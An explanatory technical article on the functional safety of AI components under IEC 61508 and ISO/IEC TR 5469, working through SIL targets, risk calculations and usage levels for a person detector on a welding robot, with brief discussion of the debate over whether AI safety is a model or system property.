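# Functional safety of AI systems in their application, and control of their security risks over the lifecycle

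## Functional safety, security and the AI lifecycle

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems and other risk-reduction measures working correctly. Examples of such systems include a valve that shuts when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high and a signal that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. The field developed around hardware and, later, conventional software. Engineers now also want to use AI in these systems, mostly machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions. These models can fail on their own or because someone deliberately makes them fail, so the people responsible for them have to manage safety and security together, from the first plans for the system until its removal.

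An AI component's level of functional safety depends on its application. For example, one company might use a model that finds people in camera images to sort holiday photographs, while another uses the same model, with the same learned parameters, to stop an industrial robot when someone walks up to it. If the model misses a person, the photo sorter puts a picture in the wrong album, but the robot's arm may keep moving and crush someone, so only the robot needs functional safety.

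### The terms of IEC 61508

The vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, adopts its definitions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints that report unchanged. Harm means physical injury, or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe system may still carry some risk. How much risk people accept varies with the context and the state of the art.

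The "equipment under control" is the machine or plant that can cause harm, here the robot. The ordinary control system that moves the arm through its work is considered separate. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. For the robot, the hazardous event is that the arm moves while a person stands within its reach. The safe state is a standstill, and the safety function is to detect the person and stop the arm in time. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as typical safety functions. A worker triggers an emergency stop by hand. The person detector would serve a protective stop, which is triggered by a sensor. The photo sorter needs no safety function, because a misfiled picture injures nobody and so there is no hazardous event.

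IEC 61508 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers first make the design itself less dangerous, for instance by choosing a lighter and slower arm. They then add guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a sensor that triggers a stop. Finally, they address the remaining risks with information for users. Functional safety belongs to the middle step, so designers add a person detector only after they have made the arm as safe as they can.

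### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures (Society of Operations Engineers, *SILs explained*). A random hardware failure happens when a part breaks or wears out, such as when a camera's image sensor or a memory cell fails. Engineers can't predict the moment of failure, but they can estimate the rate from experience with many copies of the same part. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and only changing whatever contains the cause will eliminate it.

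Egawa and Mariani distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. A failure occurs when the unit no longer does what it should. For example, if the detector's training images show nobody crouching, that gap is a fault. If a technician then crouches beside the robot and the model outputs "no person", that output is an error. If the arm keeps moving as a result, the safety function has failed.

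The remedies also differ. A second camera can take over if the first fails, but a second copy of the same model, given the same view, will not detect a crouching technician that the first copy missed.

When safety functions consisted only of hardware, functional safety focused on random failures. As software took over, the focus moved towards systematic ones. Trained models take this shift further because nearly all their failures are systematic, apart from faults in the chips that run them, even when the errors look random from outside.

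### Safety integrity levels

Once a hazard analysis has shown which safety functions a machine needs, a risk assessment of the particular application determines how dependable each must be. IEC 61508 grades this dependability in four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of university teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the numerical targets on two scales.

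| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. The probability scale applies to functions with rare demands, and the hourly scale applies to those with frequent or continuous demands. The manufacturer PR electronics puts the dividing line at one demand a year. A SIL 2 function with rare demands must fail less than once in 100 demands. With frequent demands, it must fail dangerously less than once in about 100 years, counting a year as roughly 10,000 hours. Lundteigen and Rausand cite oil well isolation as a use of SIL 3 and note that critical functions in railway signalling often require SIL 4.

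The choice of scale matters a great deal for the person detector. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. In a sealed plant room that someone enters less than once a year, this puts it on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the same detector is the only safeguard beside a robot that people approach ten times an hour, it will miss someone about once in 100 hours. That rate, 10⁻² per hour, is a thousand times the maximum for SIL 1. To reach SIL 2 there, the detector would have to miss fewer than one person in ten million.

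Even in the plant room, the measured miss rate would not be enough to give the detector a SIL. The targets in the table concern random hardware failures, whereas a model's miss on healthy hardware is a systematic failure. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the standard uses levels rather than just a reliability target because such figures mainly cover hardware, and a system full of software also fails through mistakes in specification, programming, installation and maintenance. A SIL therefore includes requirements for hardware, software and systematic integrity, and a developer must meet all of them at the assigned level. The software requirements include checklists of techniques for specification, design, choice of programming language and testing. According to an extract from the IEC's own guidance, which Omron reproduces in *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, the level affects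 how rigorously a developer must satisfy the standard's requirements.

SIL can also mean different things at different stages. The required SIL comes from the risk analysis, the claimed SIL is based on design work and tests before installation, and the achieved SIL is based on experience in operation. When a supplier describes a detector as "SIL 2", the claim applies to that component under stated conditions. It does not establish what the robot requires or how well the finished installation performs.

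### Safety, security and "AI safety"

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes harm that the system may do to its environment, which is a safety concern, from harm that the environment may do to the system, which is a security concern. If the robot arm strikes a technician because the model failed to detect her, that is a safety failure. If a former employee replaces the model file with an altered one, that is a security breach, and it becomes a safety failure only when the altered model lets the arm hit someone. Theft of the camera footage is also a security matter, though it may never injure anyone.

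Safety and security measures can work against each other, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text points out. For example, a control panel that locks after several wrong passwords keeps out intruders, but it may also lock out a worker who is trying to move a robot arm off a colleague.

Bloomfield and Rushby, whose background is in assuring critical software, insist that safety is a property of a system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. On this view, nobody can certify the person detector as safe by itself, though its developers can show that they built it carefully.

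In the AI community, "AI safety" usually means something wider than functional safety. It covers many kinds of harm, up to the loss of control over very capable future systems. Bloomfield and Rushby see a practical problem in this difference. Apart from a proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI and a related British research programme, the corporate and national frameworks for advanced AI that they examined considered only weak forms of assurance, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They also think the Seoul Commitments, which AI companies made at an international summit in 2024, focus too narrowly on existential risks that malicious users might cause. Yet companies may put advanced models into narrow products, where ordinary faults can hurt people without any malice. Functional safety covers such faults, but it has little to offer on unemployment or misinformation, because neither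 is harm as IEC 61508 defines it.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

A system must reach the same level of safety whether or not it contains AI, but AI makes it harder for the developer to show that the system reaches that level. The Bureau of Indian Standards text attributes this difficulty to several properties of learned models.

The first is the missing specification. The requirements for a light barrier can state that the machine must stop when something breaks the beam, and an engineer can trace that sentence to a circuit or a line of code and test it. In a learned detector, the training data and the loss function (the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training) take the place of such sentences. No line states that a crouching person counts as a person. The model cannot learn this without images of crouching people in the training data, and with them it will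 probably learn it, though perhaps imperfectly.

Developers of conventional systems also try to give each identified risk its own countermeasure that does not interfere with the others, and they test each one separately. Training does not allow this. A developer who adds images of crouching people to correct the misses described above adjusts the same parameters that the model uses to recognise people who stand or carry boxes. The model may then detect those people less reliably, so the developer has to test everything again.

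Testing covers less of a neural network's behaviour than of ordinary software's. The structure of ordinary software roughly matches the structure of the problem, and testers use both to choose their cases. Neural networks lack this correspondence, so many established techniques, including some in the safety standards, become inefficient or useless. Their behaviour is also hard to predict because, although a trained model is often fully deterministic, real scenes vary so much that its errors look random. Conditions also change after training, so a detector that passed every test in summer may have to handle heavy coats and low sun in winter.

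Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the implementation met its safety requirements. They attribute all the failures to the earlier work of getting those requirements right. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the manufacturer had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Verification was slow and expensive, but the industry knew how to do it. Because learned components are hard to test, they weaken this dependable step, and the earlier steps remain as hard as before. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, add a further problem because their makers do not know the eventual application and so cannot analyse its hazards.

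Established standards offer limited help. When TR 5469 was published in 2024, it noted that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade its use. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a gap between AI development methods and those that safety standards recommend, and concludes that developers will have to fill it with alternative safety arguments. TR 5469 takes a graded approach, in which the evidence needed depends on the AI component's role and on how far known methods apply to it.

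### The AI lifecycle and the safety lifecycle

Safety engineers and AI developers describe a system's lifecycle differently. IEC 61508 sets out a safety lifecycle from concept to decommissioning, in phases with prescribed inputs, activities and outputs. ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI concepts and terminology, divides the life of an AI system into broad stages. ISO/IEC 5338 gives more detail by describing processes, which a team may repeat or run in a different order. Most of these processes come from general systems engineering, but a few, such as AI data engineering, are specific to AI.

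The table condenses Annex D of TR 5469, which maps the processes of ISO/IEC 5338 to the phases of IEC 61508. The first column adds the stages of ISO/IEC 22989. Their placement is approximate because Annex D does not include them.

| Stage (ISO/IEC 22989) | Main processes (ISO/IEC 5338) | Safety lifecycle phases (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Business analysis; stakeholder and system requirements; risk management | Concept; scope; hazard and risk analysis; overall safety requirements |
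| Design and development | Architecture and design definition; knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; implementation; integration | Allocation of safety requirements; system and software design and development; integration |
| Verification and validation | Verification; validation | Validation planning; safety validation |
| Deployment | Transition | Installation and commissioning |
| Operation and monitoring | Operation; maintenance | Operation, maintenance and repair |
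| Continuous validation | Continuous validation | System safety validation |
| Re-evaluation | Maintenance | Modification and retrofit |
| Retirement | Disposal | Decommissioning or disposal |

TR 5469 recommends starting from the safety lifecycle and adapting it to AI. For the person detector, this means the team analyses the robot's hazards before anyone collects images, and can then check whether the images cover the situations the analysis found. A team that began with an existing data set would be more likely to discover hazards through the detector's errors.

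Two of the matches are looser than they appear in the table. AI data engineering falls under software design and development, but the data also largely serve as a specification, which belongs to an earlier phase in IEC 61508. A safety assessor who reads only the requirements documents would miss most of what determines the detector's behaviour. Continuous validation corresponds to system safety validation, which comes before installation in a conventional project. If developers retrain the model or its surroundings change, validation has to continue for as long as the robot runs.

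The word "validation" is easily misunderstood because it has different meanings in machine learning and functional safety. In machine learning it means checking during training whether the model has converged, so that developers know when to stop, while in functional safety it means demonstrating that the finished system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. A detector can therefore pass the machine-learning check before anyone has connected it to a robot.

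## How the application sets the safety requirement

A team can work out how dependable a safety function must be before deciding whether to build it with AI. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) treats the control system as a black box between the sensors and the machine. The required safety integrity level depends on what happens when the system behaves wrongly, so the analysis is the same for relays, ordinary software and a neural network. The technology inside matters later, when the developer has to show that the system meets that level.

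### From intended use to hazardous events

According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, risk assessment has to cover the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Suppose the robot's intended use is to weld brackets inside a fenced cell, which technicians enter only after switching off the arm. A foreseeable misuse is a technician squeezing through the gap beside the conveyor to free a jammed bracket while the arm is running. If the team considered only the intended use, it would find nobody near a moving arm and no reason to install a detector.

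The team also writes down the conditions in which the machine will work, known as its operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes it for AI systems in general. She points out that a car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in bad weather. Without stated limits, analysts cannot tell which situations they have to consider.

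Next, the team looks for hazardous events. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes several methods. In a hazard and operability study, engineers consider how each function could deviate from its purpose. For example, the robot might stop too late or stop while pressing someone against the fence. A fault tree starts from a known hazard, such as an arm that moves while a person is within reach, and traces it back to causes such as a missed detection or a worn brake. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a fault, such as a cracked lens, and traces its effect on the whole machine. Khlaaf warns that this method covers only defects in components, so a team must use it within a wider analysis.

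A wider analysis matters because a machine can hurt someone while working exactly as designed. Khlaaf separates system requirements, which describe what a system is for, from safety requirements, which prevent harm. In one of her examples, the system requirement is that an automated car must get into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. For the robot, the system requirement might be to weld a bracket every 20 seconds, and the safety requirement is that the arm must not move while a person is within reach.

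### Severity, exposure and the chance of escape

For each hazardous event, the team estimates how serious the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the danger and how likely they are to escape. All three depend on the setting. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch the robot's autonomy off before they start work and back on from a safe distance.

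The severity of the harm determines how often people will tolerate it. The British safety regulator HSE divides risks into three regions, which it explained in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites. An operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. Following current codes and good practice is generally enough for a broadly acceptable risk. A risk between these regions is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must ask what more it could do and why it has not done so, and may reject a measure because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

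As a rough example of this test, suppose a robot carries a risk of 10⁻⁵ deaths a year and an extra safeguard would remove nine-tenths of it. Over 20 years, the safeguard would prevent 0.00018 deaths on average. HSE's guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, so the benefit is worth about £300. The guidance also mentions a suggested upper limit on cost of ten times the benefit. On these figures, an operator in the middle region would have to buy a £300 safeguard but could refuse one that cost more than £3,000. Between those prices, whether the operator must buy it depends on how close the risk is to the intolerable region.

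HSE also expects operators to follow authoritative good practice whatever their own risk estimates show. If a fence is good practice for this type of robot, the operator cannot leave it out on the basis of a calculation that a camera would be enough.

### What remains for the safety function

Harm occurs if a person enters the danger zone, the safety function fails, the other safeguards also fail and the person does not escape. Multiplying the yearly number of demands by the probabilities of the other three conditions gives the frequency of harm. The team sets this equal to the tolerable frequency and solves for the probability that the safety function fails:

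**Required probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency of harm ÷ (demands per year × probability that harm is not avoided × probability that the other safeguards fail)**

The table applies this to the person detector in four settings, using only illustrative figures. The three industrial uses share a tolerable frequency of 10⁻⁵ harms a year and a 0.1 probability that the person does not escape.

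| Use of the detector | Exposure | Other safeguard | Maximum failure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs | No hazardous event | None | No limit | No SIL |
| Only stop for a robot cell | 0.5 demands a year | None | 0.0002 per demand | SIL 3 |
| Robot cell with a light curtain | 0.5 demands a year | Light curtain, fails once in 1,000 demands | 0.2 per demand | No SIL |
| Workstation shared with people | 4,000 hours a year | None | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | SIL 3 |

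The photo sorter has no hazardous event, so the formula does not apply to it. In the robot cell, someone enters while the arm is moving about once every two years. With no other safeguard, the last factor is 1 and the required figure is 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.5 × 0.1), or 0.0002, which means the safety function may fail at most once in 5,000 demands.

A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the machine when something interrupts one of them. If the curtain works independently of the detector and fails once in 1,000 demands, the requirement for the detector becomes 1,000 times weaker, and a detector that misses one person in five would be good enough. The cell still needs the detector, because the curtain alone would leave 5 × 10⁻⁵ harms a year, five times the tolerable frequency. But most of the risk reduction that has to be demonstrated now comes from the curtain, a simple device that engineers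 know how to assess.

At the shared workstation, people are near the arm throughout its 4,000 working hours a year, so any dangerous failure exposes someone. The calculation therefore uses hours instead of demands, and 10⁻⁵ ÷ (4,000 × 0.1) gives a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 10,000 years at 4,000 hours a year. If people approach the arm ten times an hour, the detector can miss at most one approach in 400 million. The robot cell and the workstation both need SIL 3, but the model's permitted miss rate per approach is far lower at the workstation.

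The estimates that go into the formula deserve as much scrutiny as the detector. If the arm moves too fast for anyone in the cell to dodge, the probability of failing to avoid it rises from 0.1 to 1, and the requirement tightens to 0.00002, which is SIL 4. Slowing the arm may therefore protect people in the cell more than improving the model would.

The result also covers the whole safety function, including the camera, the controller and the brake. Braband and Schäbe propose giving the AI part of the budget for dangerous random failures. If the robot cell's designers reserve half of the 0.0002 for hardware, the model may miss at most one person in 10,000. Software failures are usually treated as systematic, so this proposal departs from normal practice, and Khlaaf's argument counts against it. She holds that measuring software as if it failed at random does little to uncover the design faults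 behind its failures. She also doubts that anyone can quantify the novel failures of machine learning well enough to determine the tolerable risk.

Braband and Schäbe reply, in effect, that a learned model's errors are statistically predictable provided that its data represent the conditions of use. That condition is hard to meet. If the technician who frees jammed brackets always crouches, and the model always misses crouching people, the average miss rate is a poor measure of her risk. A test result above the permitted rate is good reason to reject the detector, but a result below it is not enough to accept it, because the test may not have represented the people who will enter the cell. Developers also cannot easily rely on a record of trouble-free service. Braband and Schäbe put the minimum for SIL 1 at three million failure-free hours, which is 750 years for a machine that runs 4,000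 hours a year.

### Safeguards that fail together

The detector behind the light curtain can have a weak requirement only if the two fail independently. McDermid and colleagues describe two ways in which safeguards can fail together. In a common mode failure, they fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. In a common cause failure, one problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, disables them at almost the same time. For the robot, both stop signals might pass through a single relay that sticks, or a technician might turn a key that switches off both the detector and the curtain.

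The last factor in the formula must therefore be the probability that the curtain fails when the detector has already failed, which can be much higher than the curtain's overall failure probability. Suppose one in a hundred detector failures has a cause that also disables the curtain. The last factor then rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the detector's permitted failure probability drops from 0.2 to 0.018, which is SIL 1. If the share is one in ten, the permitted probability drops to 0.002, which is SIL 2. If every detector failure also disables the curtain, the permitted probability returns to 0.0002, the same as with no curtain.

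A second camera with the same model would be a poor substitute for the curtain, because the designers could not assume that the two cameras' misses are independent, and so could not justify multiplying their miss rates. The technician's posture affects whether the curtain detects her only if she can get under or over its beams.

### Missed people and false alarms

The required failure probability limits the number of missed people but not the number of false alarms, which may determine whether anyone can use the machine. Braband and Schäbe warn that developers must weight classification errors by importance rather than simply count them. For the photo sorter, missing a person and detecting one who isn't there both put a picture in the wrong album, so overall accuracy is a fair measure. The robot, however, may crush a person it misses, while a false alarm only stops it briefly. If one image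 in 1,000 contains a person, a model that always answers "no person" is 99.9% accurate but misses every person.

Developers can often reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Many detectors give each image a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system reports a person. Braband and Schäbe illustrate this choice with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. To apply their method here, suppose the detector's scores average 0 for an empty scene and 6 for a scene with a person, both with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the threshold, the miss rate is Φ(z − 6) and the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(z). The table treats each approach as a single image and assumes the detector checks one image a second. For simplicity, it also assigns the whole failure budget to the model.

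| Use | Permitted misses | Threshold | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cell with a light curtain | 1 in 5 | 5.2 | About 3 months |
| Only stop for a robot cell | 1 in 5,000 | 2.5 | About 2½ minutes |
| Workstation shared with people | 1 in 400 million | 0.15 | About 2 seconds |

Real scores do not follow such neat curves, and Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they assume the true distribution. The calculation still shows why one model can be useful behind a light curtain and useless at the shared workstation. The model tells people from background equally well in both places, but the strict limit on misses at the workstation forces the developer to choose a threshold at which the arm hardly ever moves.

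False alarms can also create danger. If they stop production every few minutes, workers have a motive to cover the camera or bypass the stop, and the risk analysis has to include this as foreseeable misuse. In a car, a false alarm could cause hard braking on a motorway. That would be a hazardous event with its own tolerable frequency, so the developer could no longer reduce misses by accepting more false alarms.

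### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Braband and Schäbe apply the same reasoning to other AI applications. They expect a SIL to be needed for autonomous driving and for nursing robots, which give medicine and carry patients. For face recognition, the answer depends on which functions a match activates. For speech recognition, it depends on how the result is used and whether there is a safe backup. Assistance systems normally need no SIL if a person can always override them. These are only expectations, and Braband and Schäbe require a hazard and risk analysis in every case, even if it shows that no SIL is needed.

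The exemption for assistance systems deserves some caution. The formula should treat a human override as a chance of avoiding harm, which depends on how likely the person is to notice the error and react in time. A planner who reviews a suggested maintenance schedule overnight may catch most mistakes, but a driver with one second to correct the steering will catch far fewer.

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that designers often give AI a safety role it does not need. To make the AI itself safe, developers have to understand or constrain its inner workings, because testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for a safety-critical function. These constraints may remove some of the ability that made the AI attractive. Designers can avoid this problem by using a conventional safety function to prevent the AI's errors from causing harm.

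Their example is a car that uses cameras and AI for adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assist and collision avoidance. They regard only lane assist and collision avoidance as true safety functions. They suggest that the car could follow a cable in the road to stay in its lane, and use simple rules with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to avoid collisions. AI could then make the cruise control smoother without becoming critical to safety. The suggestion is less practical for lane assist, which would need a cable in every road where it is used. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving.

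According to Winther and Fredriksen, AI in the control system is mainly a reliability problem when there is an independent safety function. If AI steers the welding arm badly, the safety function stops it and the factory loses production. Their design also includes a monitor that can return control to the old, conventional controller before the safety function has to act. Without an independent safety function, the monitor and the old controller have to keep people safe by themselves. The designers must then show that the monitor reacts in time, that the old controller can still avoid the unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make that controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable if the process changes slowly enough, which is more likely for a tank that warms over several hours than for a fast robot arm.

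TR 5469 notes that AI outside a safety function can still affect it indirectly by changing how often the function has to act. Suppose a limit switch stops the arm before it swings over a walkway, and the switch had to do this once every two years under the old controller. If it has to do this once a year under an AI controller, the frequency of harm doubles even though the switch is as dependable as before. The monitor in Winther and Fredriksen's design can prevent this increase, so it contributes to safety as well as production.

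Designers who have to use AI for perception can still change the system around it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that system design has to allow for this. For example, if a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer until it can. The lower speed also gives the car more time to avoid a collision, so a recognition error is less likely to cause harm.

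### Whether safety can belong to a model

The detector's four uses support Bloomfield and Rushby's view that safety belongs to a system in its environment. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, bases a similar view on how accidents happen. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her view that "safety is a system property, not a component property". On this view, accidents rarely come from the failure of one component and more often from unintended interactions between several. The robot could hurt someone even if every part met its specification. If the technician stepped behind the arm, the detector might correctly report that it no longer sees her, and the controller might correctly restart the arm because the detector reports an empty cell.

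*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a paper mainly about healthcare, also separates safety from reliability. A reliable gun is safe to fire in an empty desert if it is pointed away from the person firing it. The gun is just as reliable in a crowded shopping centre, but firing it there is unsafe. Leveson concludes that safety depends on context and reliability does not. The claim about reliability does not apply neatly to a learned detector, because steam, poor light or unfamiliar clothing can change how often it misses people. A new setting may therefore alter the detector's reliability as well as the consequences of a miss.

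Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar position by considering misuse of language models. A phishing email may look like any other message with an urgent deadline and a link, because the malicious part is on the linked page, which the model never receives. A developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They acknowledge that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents, so the argument about the robot depends more on Leveson's reasoning than on theirs.

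This position is hard to apply to general-purpose models, whose makers do not know the eventual applications and whose users can adapt them after release. Khlaaf concludes that such a model has too many possible applications for its overall risk to be evaluated, and she calls for assessing each intended use separately. But if models were assessed only for specific applications, nobody would examine a model until it was already in many products, and the companies building those products might be unable to inspect or retrain it.

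Some capabilities are also dangerous in many settings. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 2* distinguishes clearly dangerous capabilities, which developers can try to remove one by one, from generic ones such as writing, whose danger depends on their use. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, any product that gives users unrestricted access to the model may provide the same guidance. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

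The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce some content whatever the context, including sexual images of children. They would also keep red teaming, in which testers look for harmful uses, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They are more sceptical about biological weapons, arguing that the information is already on the internet and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing the organisms and spreading them. This argument depends partly on what models could do in early 2024, and a model that could guide the laboratory work would weaken it.

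McDermid and colleagues compare the two kinds of assessment using the "critical capability levels" in Google DeepMind's safety framework as it stood at the start of 2025. These levels are thresholds for abilities such as automating cyberattacks or helping to develop biological threats. They argue that, in safety engineering terms, the levels are neither hazards nor failure modes, and liken them to "particular risks", which are single events with far-reaching consequences, such as an aircraft engine bursting and cutting power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The capability alone does not determine the outcome. A model that can acquire resources to run more copies of itself might do serious damage, or it might use them for something harmless, such as producing pictures of cats.

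As a middle course, a supplier can analyse a component without knowing the final product. The automotive standard ISO 26262 calls this a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues found such an analysis difficult even for an electric motor, because the supplier has to consider every possible arrangement, such as one motor for each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. The supplier of a person detector could at least state the camera height, lighting and distances it assumed, and the robot's builder could check whether they match the cell. A list of assumptions for a general-purpose model would have no obvious end.

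Model assessments can still help people analyse a particular application. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a language model that a developer fine-tunes to calculate voyage plans for autonomous ships. Tests of the original model might show how often it makes arithmetic errors. The ship's designers would still have to work out where a wrong plan could lead, how quickly the ship could change course and whether another system would detect the mistake before the ship ran aground.

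## How the AI's role determines the evidence needed

A required failure probability does not specify what evidence would show that a trained network meets it. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses this by grading an AI component in two ways. Its usage level, from A1 to D, describes how directly the component affects a safety function. Its technology class, from I to III, describes how far known methods can show that the component has the properties it needs. The combination indicates whether the developer can follow existing standards, has to add other methods, or has no known way to produce enough evidence.

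### Usage levels

The table gives the six levels with illustrative examples from the welding robot.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically | The person detector stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically | A model checks the camera for a dirty lens and alerts a technician |
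| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the code that decides when the arm must stop |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that cannot | An AI tool writes the code for a fault log |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model slows the arm when someone nears the cell, so the light curtain has to stop it less often |
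| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer counts visitors for production statistics |

Some of these borders depend on the rest of the design. According to a note to level A2, the evaluation can change with the importance of a diagnostic function. For example, if a dirty lens blinds the detector and nothing else would reveal it, the lens check matters far more than it would if a technician also cleaned the lens every morning.

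Level C includes AI that reduces risk further, as long as the acceptable level of risk does not depend on it. In the robot cell, the light curtain alone left the frequency of harm at five times the tolerable limit, so the detector belongs at A1, even though it may miss one person in five and needs no SIL. If a higher fence cut entries from one every two years to one every ten, the curtain alone would meet the target and the same detector could move to level C. A team needs both the usage level and the SIL because they measure different things.

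Level D requires enough segregation and control of behaviour to keep the AI from affecting the safety function. Levels C and D can be hard to tell apart, as a recent design for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen shows. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system that estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see the forecast with its margin of uncertainty and can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches the lowest concentration at which it can burn, about 4% in air. Because the AI is not part of the shutdown, Flehmig and colleagues place it at level D.

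Yet Flehmig and colleagues want operators to use the forecasts to avoid shutdowns, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Accurate forecasts would reduce shutdowns. A falsely reassuring one might lead operators to ignore a leak they would otherwise have stopped, so the shutdown system would have to act more often. That system would still work, as Flehmig and colleagues stress, but level C seems a better fit than level D. The choice matters because level D places no special demands on the evidence for the AI and allows it to keep learning in service. The evidence so far comes from experiments in an open-ended channel, since Flehmig and colleagues know of no open data from inside a ship. The average error in the forecast concentration was nearly twice the precision of the sensors.

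### Technology classes

A component belongs to class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. It belongs to class II if those standards are not enough, but the developer can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It belongs to class III if the existing standards do not work and no such methods are available.

An AI component that learns from data can still be class I. According to TR 5469, engineers can sometimes analyse and verify learned parameters after training, or turn them into general engineering knowledge. For example, a team might fit a straight line to measurements to predict how much further the arm travels when it carries a heavier load. The line has two parameters, and an engineer can compare both with the physics of the brake. Engineers cannot check the millions of parameters in a neural network this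 way, because those parameters need not correspond to anything in human reasoning.

A single product usually contains elements of several classes. The detector consists of a trained network, software libraries that do the arithmetic, a compiler that translates the model into machine code, and a chip that runs it. Engineers can review the libraries like other software, which puts them in class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in class II or III. The team can then use new methods only for the parts that need them, but the safety analysis must still cover every part.

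Annex A of TR 5469 assesses which techniques in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, suit AI. Tracing requirements, controlling versions and measuring response times work much as they do for conventional software. Coding rules suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. A limit on the size of a software module would have to become a limit on the number of nodes, connections or layers in the network.

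Branch coverage measures how many of the alternative paths through a program's code the tests have executed. It reveals little about a deep neural network, which typically has no such branches. One picture of an empty cell could exercise nearly all the code that runs the detector without showing whether the detector recognises a crouching technician.

### Combining the level and the class

The two grades produce the following table, condensed from clause 6.

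| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing functional safety concepts | Existing concepts plus additional requirements for each level | No sufficient set of methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing functional safety concepts | Existing functional safety concepts | Existing functional safety concepts |

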